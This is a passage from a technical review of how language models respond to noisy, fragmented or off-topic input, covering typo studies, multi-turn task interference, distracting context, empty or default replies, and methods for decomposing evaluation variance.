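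The responses also show a more visible kind of repair. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem in 67% of its responses before solving it. Its answers were right 93% of the time when this version was correct, 28% when it contained a mistake, and 33% when the model skipped this step. A model can therefore give a wrong answer to noisy input because it misread the problem, even if it correctly solved the version it wrote out.

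None of these results show how models respond to input that switches between languages or is transliterated. In the multilingual typo experiment, performance dropped more in Bengali and Hindi than in English, but each question was in a single language, and the experiment didn't count replies in the wrong language.

Replies in the wrong language deserve their own category. If someone asks about an egg in a mixture of English and Russian, "Около шести минут" ("about six minutes") is a good answer, because the sender evidently reads Russian. The same reply to a message entirely in English is correct but may be useless. It is neither a default reply nor an irrelevant one, and a judge that reads both languages might mark it as correct and miss the problem. In the experiments on translation prompts, badly corrupted instructions led models to translate into the wrong language, so the reply's language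 is worth checking whenever a message contains more than one language.

### Where empty replies could be hiding

These are the measurements that each study reports in its main results:

| Study | What it measured | Empty or default replies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy | Not separated from wrong answers |
| *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* | Task scores | Not counted |
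| Ganesh and colleagues | Accuracy | Scored as wrong, rate not reported |
| Joshi and colleagues | Accuracy and similar scores, overlap with reference answers | Not counted |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Accuracy, whether the response rewrote the problem | Not counted |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Accuracy, change in internal vectors | Not counted |
| *How Perturbations Propagate* | Change in output and internal vectors | Not counted |
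| Tran | Which fixed option the model ranks highest | Impossible in this test |

Accuracy still sets an upper limit. On a test with open answers, an empty, default or irrelevant reply can't be correct, so the share of such replies $E$ is at most the share of wrong answers:

$$E \le 1 - A'$$

DeepSeek-Reasoner answered 90.4% of the problems correctly when every longer word was shuffled, so at most 9.6% of its replies can have been empty, default or irrelevant, which is a useful limit given how unreadable the text was. With four typos in every word, its accuracy was 16.0%, so up to 84% of its replies could have been of these kinds, and that limit is too high to be of much use.

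Some of the test settings could easily have produced empty replies. Ganesh and colleagues allowed only 20 tokens per reply and stopped generation at the first line break. One small reasoning model scored zero on the voice-assistant requests even without typos, because it used all 20 tokens on reasoning. A related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, lost the most accuracy to typos in the table above. It may have misunderstood the misspelled requests, or reasoned about them for longer and run out of tokens. Either would lower the published accuracy, so the raw outputs are needed to tell which happened.

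Zhuo and colleagues report a similarly puzzling result. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B solved 88.2% of problems when 70% of the words were shuffled but only 58.0% when all of them were. With reasoning off, its score fell from 76.0% to 71.6%. If the reasoning had begun to hit a token limit, that would explain why the sudden drop occurred only with reasoning on, but the model may instead have abandoned correct readings as it reasoned.

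Labiosa and colleagues found this problem in their own work. They trained a model to be less sensitive to noise, and its accuracy appeared to rise by 7.3 points. However, the token limit was too low, and the scoring software treated truncated reasoning as an empty answer. With a sufficient limit, the same trained model scored 3.5 points worse than the original.

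## Abrupt changes of topic and irrelevant text

A message can be spelled perfectly and still get a bad answer because of the text around it. There are three common situations:

| Situation | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the task | Six film reviews to label as positive or negative, then "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" | "About six minutes", with no label |
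| One message contains unrelated material | "My sister's train gets in at nine. How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" | "About six minutes", with nothing about trains |
| The request arrives in fragments | "How long should I boil an egg?", then "I like the yolk soft", then "It's a quail egg" | After the last message, "About two and a half minutes" |

A model that labels the egg question "positive" has given an irrelevant reply. If it still recommends six minutes for the quail egg, its answer is on topic but outdated. Most of the failures in this research are outdated or wrong answers.

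### How earlier turns affect the next answer

Nothing in the sequence of tokens that a chat model receives marks the film reviews as finished, so attention can still draw on them.

Content from earlier in a conversation can end up in a new answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", a different method. The model kept a UMAP setting, which introduced a bug. Without its previous reply in the conversation, it wrote correct code.

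A model may also imitate the form of its earlier replies. If it has just labelled six reviews, those replies act as examples, and models are good at continuing a pattern. This helps if the next message is another review, but could harm the response if the message is about something else.

The last problem is an early guess that the model never revises. In a simulated conversation from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), a user wanted a calorie total. Llama-3.1-8B made up four pastries in its first reply and kept updating its assumptions as the real details arrived. Its final answer gave the calories for only the blueberry muffins, which was half of the calculation.

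Huang and colleagues estimated how often GPT-5.2 relies too heavily on its earlier replies in real conversations. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 104 of 729 responses (14.3%). In the largest category, 39 responses stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. Qwen3-4B did the same when a user asked it to "reflect" on some code and it wrote another version of the code. Those 39 GPT-5.2 responses (5.3%) give the closest estimate here of how often irrelevant replies occur in ordinary use, but some probably just missed a detail.

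To test whether the earlier replies caused the problem, the researchers replaced them with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged responses. The problem disappeared from all 96 responses in the three main categories. This result is not conclusive, because unrelated text leaves nothing to carry over, and some flags would have disappeared in any rerun, by chance or because the classifier had been wrong the first time.

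### When the user changes the task

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave four models a conversation made up of one task and then a final message with another. They wrote the correct answers into the conversation themselves, so the models' own mistakes couldn't affect the result. The table shows how accuracy on 99 algebra questions changed after six earlier exchanges, relative to accuracy with no conversation at all:

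| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no change of task) | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| Summarising news | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |

These percentages make the effect look larger than it is. GPT-4 answered 58 of the questions correctly without any history, and its worst drop was about five answers. Mistral-7B answered 21 of 99 correctly without history, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so its gains and losses mean very little. When the final task was judging film reviews, switching from another task changed accuracy by between −5.3% and +2.7%.

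The paper also proposes a measure of sensitivity that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Let $u$ be the final message, $h$ the earlier conversation, and $r^*$ the model's most probable reply to $u$ alone. The sensitivity is the average, over many messages and conversations, of

$$\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}$$

A value of 0 means that the conversation left the probability of the original reply unchanged. For Llama-2-7B, film reviews before algebra gave 9.91, so the original reply typically became about 20,000 times less probable. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that is only about 10% less per token. The highest value in the experiment, 31.51, came from algebra before algebra, where the task stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed. A high value is therefore evidence that the reply changed, but not that it got worse.

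Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, extended the experiment to models that accept pictures. After five earlier exchanges, performance changed as follows:

| Model | From text tasks to picture tasks | From picture tasks to text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −35.5% | −4.5% |
| Gemma-3n | −42.7% | −7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | −29.0% | −0.8% |
| Pixtral | −19.0% | −3.2% |

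The losses in the first column are large, but they are measured against a different baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared each score with the score for no conversation, whereas Kawarada and colleagues compared it with the score after five examples of the same task. Suppose a model scores 60 with no conversation, 75 after five examples of the same task, and 60 after five examples of another. Gupta and colleagues' 2024 method would show no loss from changing the task, while Kawarada and colleagues' 2026 method would show a loss of 20%. The picture tasks call for very short answers or captions in a particular style, which examples of the same task make clear, so much of the loss may come from not having those examples.

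The results offer some support for the idea that models imitate the format of earlier answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, the loss after five exchanges was 18.5% when the two tasks required different answer formats and 11.9% when they required the same format. Pixtral showed no such difference.

A model has to detect a change of topic before it can set the old topic aside. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and prompted ten models, at each user message, to judge whether the topic had changed and list the earlier turns that were still relevant. At a change of topic, the correct list is empty. In conversations made of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B listed at least one old turn at 88% of the changes, GPT-4o-mini at 45%, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 at less than 1%. In casual chat, which was harder, the figure rose to 31% for o3 and 100%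 for GPT-4o-mini. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came late in the conversation.

A model that lists an old turn as relevant may still answer the new question well, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test the answers. The newest models in these three experiments date from 2025, so it is unclear how much a plain change of task affects the latest ones.

### When the request arrives in fragments

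Fragmented requests cause larger and better-documented losses. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions from existing tests into parts, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one fact per message. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. If the melting rate comes last, a model that answers before seeing it will get three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

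The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per instruction. When the instruction was split over several turns, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received it all at once. When the same fragments arrived as a list in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the loss comes mainly from spreading the facts over several turns and not from rewording them.

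The paper divides this loss into two parts. If $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the scores from $N$ runs of the same instruction, on a scale of 0 to 100, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\\
\text{aptitude} &= \text{90th percentile of } S\\
\text{unreliability} &= \text{90th percentile} - \text{10th percentile}
\end{aligned}$$

Aptitude describes a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers compute each measure per instruction and then average over instructions. Their worked example has ten instructions with ten runs each, and every run either succeeds (100) or fails (0):

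| Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request: 9 instructions always succeed, 1 never does | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Fragments: 6 always succeed, 4 never do | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Fragments: 3 succeed in 6 runs, 6 succeed in 7 runs, 1 never does | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Fragments: 3 always succeed, 5 succeed in 6 runs, 2 never do | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper gives 60 for the last figure, but five mixed instructions out of ten make 50.)

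The real results were closest to the third row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, so good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

A small drop in aptitude means that a user who tries several times will probably get a right answer eventually, but the model may still be much worse than before on any one try. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, and with ten runs, an instruction that succeeds twice gets the same aptitude as one that succeeds every time, assuming percentiles are interpolated in the usual way. If a model's chance of success fell from 100% to 60% on every instruction, its aptitude would hardly change, while its unreliability would rise from 0 to about 96.

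Unreliability persists even without random sampling. With a temperature of 0 for both the model and the simulated user, it was still about 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3 and 7 points with complete instructions. Small numerical differences can still change a word in an early reply, and every later turn builds on that reply.

Early guesses seem to be part of the explanation. On programming and maths, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Early attempts scored lower even though they had an advantage, because the simulation ended as soon as any answer was correct. But the simulation did not fix when the model first answered, so the two groups may have contained different problems.

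The models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, each message supplied new documents. After eight messages, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message and only about 8% each to those from the second and third.

Translation was an exception. When Laban and colleagues supplied a document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. Each new message added text to translate but didn't change the translation of the earlier sentences. In the snowball problem, by contrast, one new fact changes the whole answer.

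### Fragmented requests on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with newer models and the same six tasks. These are the average losses when the request arrived in fragments:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 points |

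The problem has shrunk but persists. GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's in the same experiment. Comparing GPT-5.6 Luna with the 2025 results would exaggerate the progress, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points in those results. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete requests but not the smallest loss.

Li and colleagues then tested how much of the loss comes from the models' own earlier replies. They replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On average this recovered only 2.7 points of a typical loss of 14 to 22, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool-calling tasks and fell by 13.3 points on programming, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. Among conversations scored as pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became passes and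 195 of 1,329 passes became failures.

An early guess can therefore ruin a conversation, but deleting everything the model has written is about as likely to remove useful work as a mistake. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of this improvement was luck, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and even identical reruns often differed. When they compared 219 replacements with reruns that changed nothing, 57 of the replacements did better and 35 did worse.

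Several other 2026 papers found similar losses. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a loss on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real conversations with patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, the later questions differed from the first and may simply have been harder.

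Training can recover much of the accuracy that models lose when a request arrives in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait for the whole request before answering, and its accuracy on fragmented requests rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### Unrelated material in the same message

Research on irrelevant text began with school maths problems. If Anna has three apples, buys four more and has a brother aged twelve, she has seven apples, but a distracted model might add the twelve. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a set of such problems and found that one irrelevant sentence could greatly reduce the accuracy of the models of the time. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, precisely controlled the amount of distracting material and found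 that it affected both the steps that models chose and the arithmetic within those steps.

More recent models still have this weakness, at least in difficult cases. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added random documents, irrelevant chat histories and misleading passages to 11 existing tests, and performance fell by up to 80% in the worst case. Some of the added passages were chosen to look relevant, so a stray off-topic remark should do much less damage. Longer reasoning made the results worse, and the models attended disproportionately to the distracting text.

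Irrelevant text doesn't always lower a model's score. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) studied irrelevant instructions placed before a question. A program wrote 24 instructions about personas, rituals or style, kept the five that gave the highest accuracy, varied them, and repeated this for three rounds. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven tests with the selected instructions, compared with 60.1% with the best standard prompt, which asked it to break problems into steps. On the three smaller models, the irrelevant instructions did about as well as the best alternatives.

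The program also searched for other effects and found irrelevant instructions that made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on nearly every question in a difficult science test. Like an attack, these instructions came from a search, so they show a possible effect of irrelevant text rather than its typical effect.

The improvement in accuracy may have little to do with the irrelevant content. On school maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 54% with one of the standard prompts and 92% with the irrelevant instructions. Qwen3-30B, an older model of similar size, scored 94% on the same kind of problem in Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, so the 54% suggests that many responses were cut short or in the wrong format. The irrelevant instructions also told the model to answer directly, which could have fixed the problem. On the science test, instructions made mostly of meaningless characters, with just enough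 English to specify the format, worked equally well.

### Whether these models gave empty or default replies

None of these studies reports a rate of empty responses. Laban and colleagues used software to sort every reply into seven categories, including "refusal" and "missing" (an empty response), but their paper gives no counts for either.

Li and colleagues may have excluded some empty responses. They had usable scores for 3,033 of the 3,135 fragmented conversations and treated incomplete requests as missing data, not as failures. The other 102 may have ended in network errors or blank answers. All models had a limit of 1,000 output tokens, which is low for any model whose hidden reasoning counts toward it. Even if all 102 were failures, counting them would lower the average score by only about 3%.

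Gupta and colleagues counted replies from which their software couldn't extract an answer. With no earlier conversation, GPT-3.5 gave 7 such replies to the 99 algebra questions and 18 to 222 questions about ageing. A change of task made these replies more common for some models, but which models were affected depended on the task. The count combines blanks and refusals with replies such as "positive/negative", so it is only an upper limit on the number of empty and default replies.

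Kawarada and colleagues' paper includes a clear example of a default reply. After several questions about pictures, a user asks for the capital of France, and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't find the image." The exchange is invented, though, and it shows a switch from pictures to text, where the measured losses were small.

The most suspicious scores come from Batorski and colleagues, who took irrelevant instructions that had worked on a multiple-choice medical test and used them on school maths. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 0.13% of the problems right with these instructions and 38% with instructions found for maths. A score of 0.13% is hard to explain by bad arithmetic. The model may have replied with a letter, as the medical test requires, or with nothing at all. Reading a few dozen of the raw responses would show what it did.

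O'Hare counted empty responses, and irrelevant background text made no clear difference to how many there were. Extra text after a tool result is still the best-documented way a conversation can cause an empty response.

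## Measuring how much responses vary

When a model answers a clean question correctly and a misspelled version wrongly, the misspelling isn't necessarily the cause, because the model might also have failed if the tester had sent the clean question again. To measure the effect of noise, a tester has to separate it from variation that would have occurred anyway.

### Where the variance comes from

Scores in a test vary for three reasons. Some questions are harder than others. The same question can get different scores in different words, which is wording variance. And the same wording can get different scores on different runs, which is sampling variance. Let $Y$ be the score of one response, $\mu_{qw}$ the average over many runs of wording $w$ of question $q$, and $\mu_q$ the average of $\mu_{qw}$ over that question's wordings. Then

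$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_q(\mu_q)}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\operatorname{Var}_w(\mu_{qw})\right]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q,w}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid q, w)\right]}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Suppose that a test has just four pass-or-fail questions with two wordings each, and that a model answers correctly at these rates:

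| Question about | Clean wording | Misspelled wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tax | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Trains | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chess | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The total variance is 0.25. Differences between questions contribute 0.125, wording contributes 0.0625 (all from the tax question), and sampling contributes 0.0625 (all from the train question). The tax and train questions have the same average, but someone asking about tax should fix the spelling, while someone asking about trains should ask the same question again.

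In practice the true rates are unknown. The tester takes $n$ questions, writes $k$ wordings of each, and runs every wording $m$ times. Three variances come straight from the data: $s^2_{\text{run}}$, the average variance among runs of the same wording; $s^2_{\text{word}}$, the average variance among the wording averages within a question; and $s^2_{\text{question}}$, the variance among the question averages. The estimates are

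$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sampling} &= s^2_{\text{run}}\\
\text{wording} &= s^2_{\text{word}} - s^2_{\text{run}}/m\\
\text{questions} &= s^2_{\text{question}} - s^2_{\text{word}}/k
\end{aligned}$$

The subtractions are necessary because averages of a few runs differ by luck, even when the wording makes no difference. (An estimate can come out slightly negative for the same reason, and usually means that the true value is close to zero.)

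This design needs several questions, at least two wordings of each, and at least two runs of each wording. With only one run per wording, the train question might pass when clean and fail when misspelled, and look just like the tax question. If each question has only one wording, researchers can't separate variance due to wording from differences in difficulty between questions.

A study of noise also has to separate the average effect of noise from the variance. If misspelling lowers every score by exactly five points, the tester should report that as a loss of accuracy. The wording variance of interest is then among different misspelled versions of the same question.

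Missing data can bias all of these estimates. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which ran 11 models on 19 prompts three times each, reports that only 557 of the 627 planned outputs remained. A model that failed on a prompt once was more likely to fail on it again, so the remaining data over-represent models that finish their responses. Four combinations of model and prompt had no output at all. Leaving such cases out removes some of the least reliable behaviour from the variance estimate.

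### Why temperature zero is not enough

Hosted models often give different responses to the same input even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and sampling variance should disappear. Running each input once at that setting may therefore not be enough. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the causes of this variation.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. A hosted service processes many users' requests together in batches, and which requests are in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In the paper's example, a model is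 completing a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A small change in the arithmetic puts "butter" ahead, and the rest of the text may then be completely different.

Providers also change their hardware and software, and sometimes update a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs, and supplies a fingerprint of the system's configuration so developers can notice changes. Engineers can make the arithmetic reproducible by fixing the order in which numbers are added, but this slows the system.

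The same review cites work in which accuracy on an identical test at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs, and evidence that final answers are usually steadier than the text around them. A tester who uses temperature zero should therefore still repeat some of the requests and report how many results changed. The test temperature should also match the application's, since a test at temperature zero gives little information about sampling variance in a chatbot that runs at temperature 1.

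### What empty responses do to the variance

Suppose that graders score responses from 0 to 10, that a model's answers have a mean of $a$ and a variance of $s^2$, and that a share $p$ of its responses are empty and score 0. Then

$$\text{mean} = (1-p)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = (1-p)\,s^2 + p(1-p)\,a^2$$

If a model's answers have a mean score of 8 and a variance of 1, but 5% of its responses are empty and score 0, the empty responses lower the overall mean by only 0.4 points, to 7.6. They raise the variance from 1 to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 64 = 3.99$.

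| Empty responses | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 7.92 | 1.62 |
| 5% | 7.60 | 3.99 |
| 20% | 6.40 | 11.04 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 16.50 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model that never answers is perfectly consistent, as the last row shows, so a low variance is a good result only if the mean is also good.

A high variance doesn't prove that a model gives empty responses, either. A model that always answers, but scores 5.6 on half of its responses and 9.6 on the other half, has a mean of 7.6 and a variance of 4.00, almost the same as for the model with 5% blanks.

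Decomposing the variance helps narrow down the cause of the blanks. In the 5% example, blanks add 3.04 to the variance. If they occur at random across requests, this amount is part of the sampling variance. If every question has a few wordings that always produce a blank, it is part of the wording variance. If 5% of the questions produce a blank regardless of wording, it is part of the variance between questions.

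For pass-or-fail scores, the total variance contains no extra information at all. If a model answers a share $A$ of the questions correctly, the variance is $A(1-A)$. A model with 80% correct answers and 20% wrong ones has a variance of 0.16, and so does a model with 80% correct answers, 15% wrong ones and 5% blanks. The only way to find the blanks is to count them. (The variance can still divide differently among questions, wording and sampling, so the decomposition remains useful.)

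### Spread between formats

Much of the research on wording uses simpler measures than these variance estimates. One is the spread, the accuracy under the best prompt format minus the accuracy under the worst. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) generated formats that differed only in details such as punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The format could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, the order reversed by at least two points under another about 14% of the time.

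These models are several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The spread also grows with the number of formats tested, so spreads from studies that test different numbers of formats aren't directly comparable. If accuracy follows a bell curve across formats, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten formats and 5.0 with a hundred. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles would be a better measure because it stabilizes as the number of formats grows.

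In the paper's appendix, Sclar and colleagues computed the share of outputs under each format that matched any of the valid options, right or wrong. This share's correlation with accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the Llama models and between 0.93 and 0.96 for the Falcon models, so the format often affected whether the model gave a recognisable answer. Part of the correlation is automatic, because a correct answer has to be a valid one. The unmatched outputs may also include good answers in an unexpected form, as well as blanks and irrelevant text. Still, when accuracy drops under some format, it's worth checking first whether the model still answers.

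The best and worst formats can also depend on the choice of questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts on five random sets of questions with three small models. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, a different prompt ranked first on each of the five sets of 200 questions. The full rankings agreed moderately well (an average correlation of 0.595), so bad prompts tended to stay near the bottom, but the order near the top was largely due to chance. Anyone who reports the spread between the best and worst formats should therefore retest those two on new questions.

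### Changes in the probability of a reply

POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index from Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, doesn't use accuracy. It takes $N$ wordings $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of a request and the model's reply $y_j$ to each one, and measures how much the probability of each reply changes when another wording replaces its own:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

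Here $L_j$ is the number of tokens in reply $y_j$. The index for one request, $\psi$, is the average of $d_{ij}$ over all pairs of different wordings, counting each pair in both directions. The index for a dataset is the average of $\psi$ over its requests.

Suppose a model replies "About six minutes" to the clean egg question and "Six to seven minutes" to the misspelled one. The first reply has four tokens, and its log-probability is −2 after the clean question and −4 after the misspelled one, a change of 0.5 per token. The second reply has five tokens, and its log-probability is −3 after the misspelled question and −5.5 after the clean one, also a change of 0.5 per token. The index is therefore 0.5, which means that switching the wording makes a typical token about 1.65 times less probable.

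The paper's results allow a comparison between spelling errors and other changes. These are the values for the chat version of Llama-3-8B:

| Change | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.087 | 0.184 |
| Different template | 1.048 | 0.150 |
| Paraphrase | 0.134 | 0.413 |

On multiple-choice questions, spelling errors had the smallest effect in seven of the eight models, and changing the prompt template had by far the largest effect in all eight. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced the index considerably. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions weren't reliably less sensitive.

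The index can detect a loss of confidence that doesn't change the reply. But it requires token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide. It also ignores correctness, so a model that confidently gives the same refusal to every wording gets an excellent score. The formula divides by the reply's length, so the index is undefined for empty replies unless the end token counts as part of the reply.

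In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) compared the text of replies as well as probabilities and internal vectors. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by changing the prompts' tone, spacing, punctuation, capital letters and sentence structure. For each prompt, they computed the root mean square of the changes from the original so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel out. No model was stable on every measure, and the text of the replies was the least stable.

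This finding is weaker than it may seem because one of the measures was BLEU, an overlap score from translation research. "About six minutes" and "Boil it for 6 min" share almost no words, so they count as a large change even though both are right, as would a blank response. The tests used a temperature of zero, but hosted models still show some differences between runs at that setting, which would add to the measured instability.

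### Average, strict and at-least-once accuracy

For questions with a definite answer, three kinds of accuracy are easier to interpret. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all questions and wordings. Strict accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording tested. At-least-once accuracy is the share it answers correctly under at least one wording.

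An empty response affects each measure differently:

| Measure | Effect of one empty response |
|---|---|
| Spread | Lowers the accuracy of one format |
| POSIX | Undefined unless the end token counts |
| Average accuracy | Counts as one wrong answer |
| Strict accuracy | Makes the whole question count as a failure |
| At-least-once accuracy | No effect if another wording gets a correct answer |

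(The gap between good and bad runs of a conversation, which Laban and colleagues call unreliability, mostly reflects sampling variance, since the underlying instruction stays the same.)

Strict accuracy falls and at-least-once accuracy rises as the tester adds wordings, so neither means much without the number of wordings. At-least-once accuracy is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses at random will get 99.9% of them right at least once in ten attempts.

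### How thirteen models handled reworded questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 13 models on two tests of factual knowledge and two of maths. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Software discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and then any that failed two separate checks of meaning. The paraphrases are correctly spelled, so the study measures sensitivity to wording rather than to typos.

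Average accuracy usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Strict accuracy was much lower. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested:

| Test | Original wording | Average | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
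| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

The study also compared each model's result on the original wording of a question with its most common result across all the wordings. The two differed most often for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on MATH-500, where the only possible results were right and wrong. They differed on 23% of questions for that model and on 4.9% for GPT-4.1 on the same test.

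The factual tests had a third possible result, "not attempted", which included replies such as "I don't know". GPT-4.1's result changed on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions. The published rates imply that about 4.3% of all questions went from right to not right and about 4.4% went from not right to right, so the score hardly changed. The remaining 5% or so switched between a wrong answer and no attempt. GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions, but only about 5% of all questions changed between right and not right. Most of its changes were in whether it attempted an answer, which is closely related to default replies.

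The strict scores also show that failures concentrate in certain questions. Each GSM8K question had about nine wordings, including the original. If GPT-4.1 had an equal and independent chance of failing on each wording, an average accuracy of 89.7% would give a strict accuracy of around 36%. The actual figure was 70.0%, so GPT-4.1 answered many questions correctly under every wording and failed repeatedly on a minority.

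Paraphrases that changed a question's meaning may have caused some of those failures. When people compared the GSM8K paraphrases with the originals, they agreed with the software's approval 92.4% of the time. If 7.6% of paraphrases changed the meaning and were spread randomly, about half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. Under strict scoring, a model could then lose the whole question even if it correctly answered what it was asked. All 13 models, strong and weak, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy on GSM8K, as one would expect if the questions caused part of the loss. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter check that raised agreement to about 97.7%. The gap between strict and at-least-once accuracy remained substantial, so bad paraphrases can't explain all of it.

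At-least-once accuracy was sometimes 30 points above accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues read this as knowledge that the models have but can't always retrieve. To recover some of it, they had seven models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose in six of the seven, but the wrong answers rose too:

| Model | Change in correct | Change in wrong | Change in not attempted |
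|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +3.1 | +28.7 | −31.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.4 | +0.2 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −2.5 | −6.6 | +9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | +1.8 | +14.8 | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.0 | +7.1 | −8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.6 | +19.4 | −20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.3 | +28.0 | −29.3 |

In five of the six models that improved, wrong answers increased by more than correct ones. GPT-3.5 gave about ten extra answers for every extra correct one, and the share of its attempted answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. Only GPT-4.1 improved in the way one would expect if the models had hidden knowledge. Paraphrasing seems mostly to have made the other five guess more often.

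### Is sensitivity to wording a flaw in the model?

The usual argument that it is has four premises:

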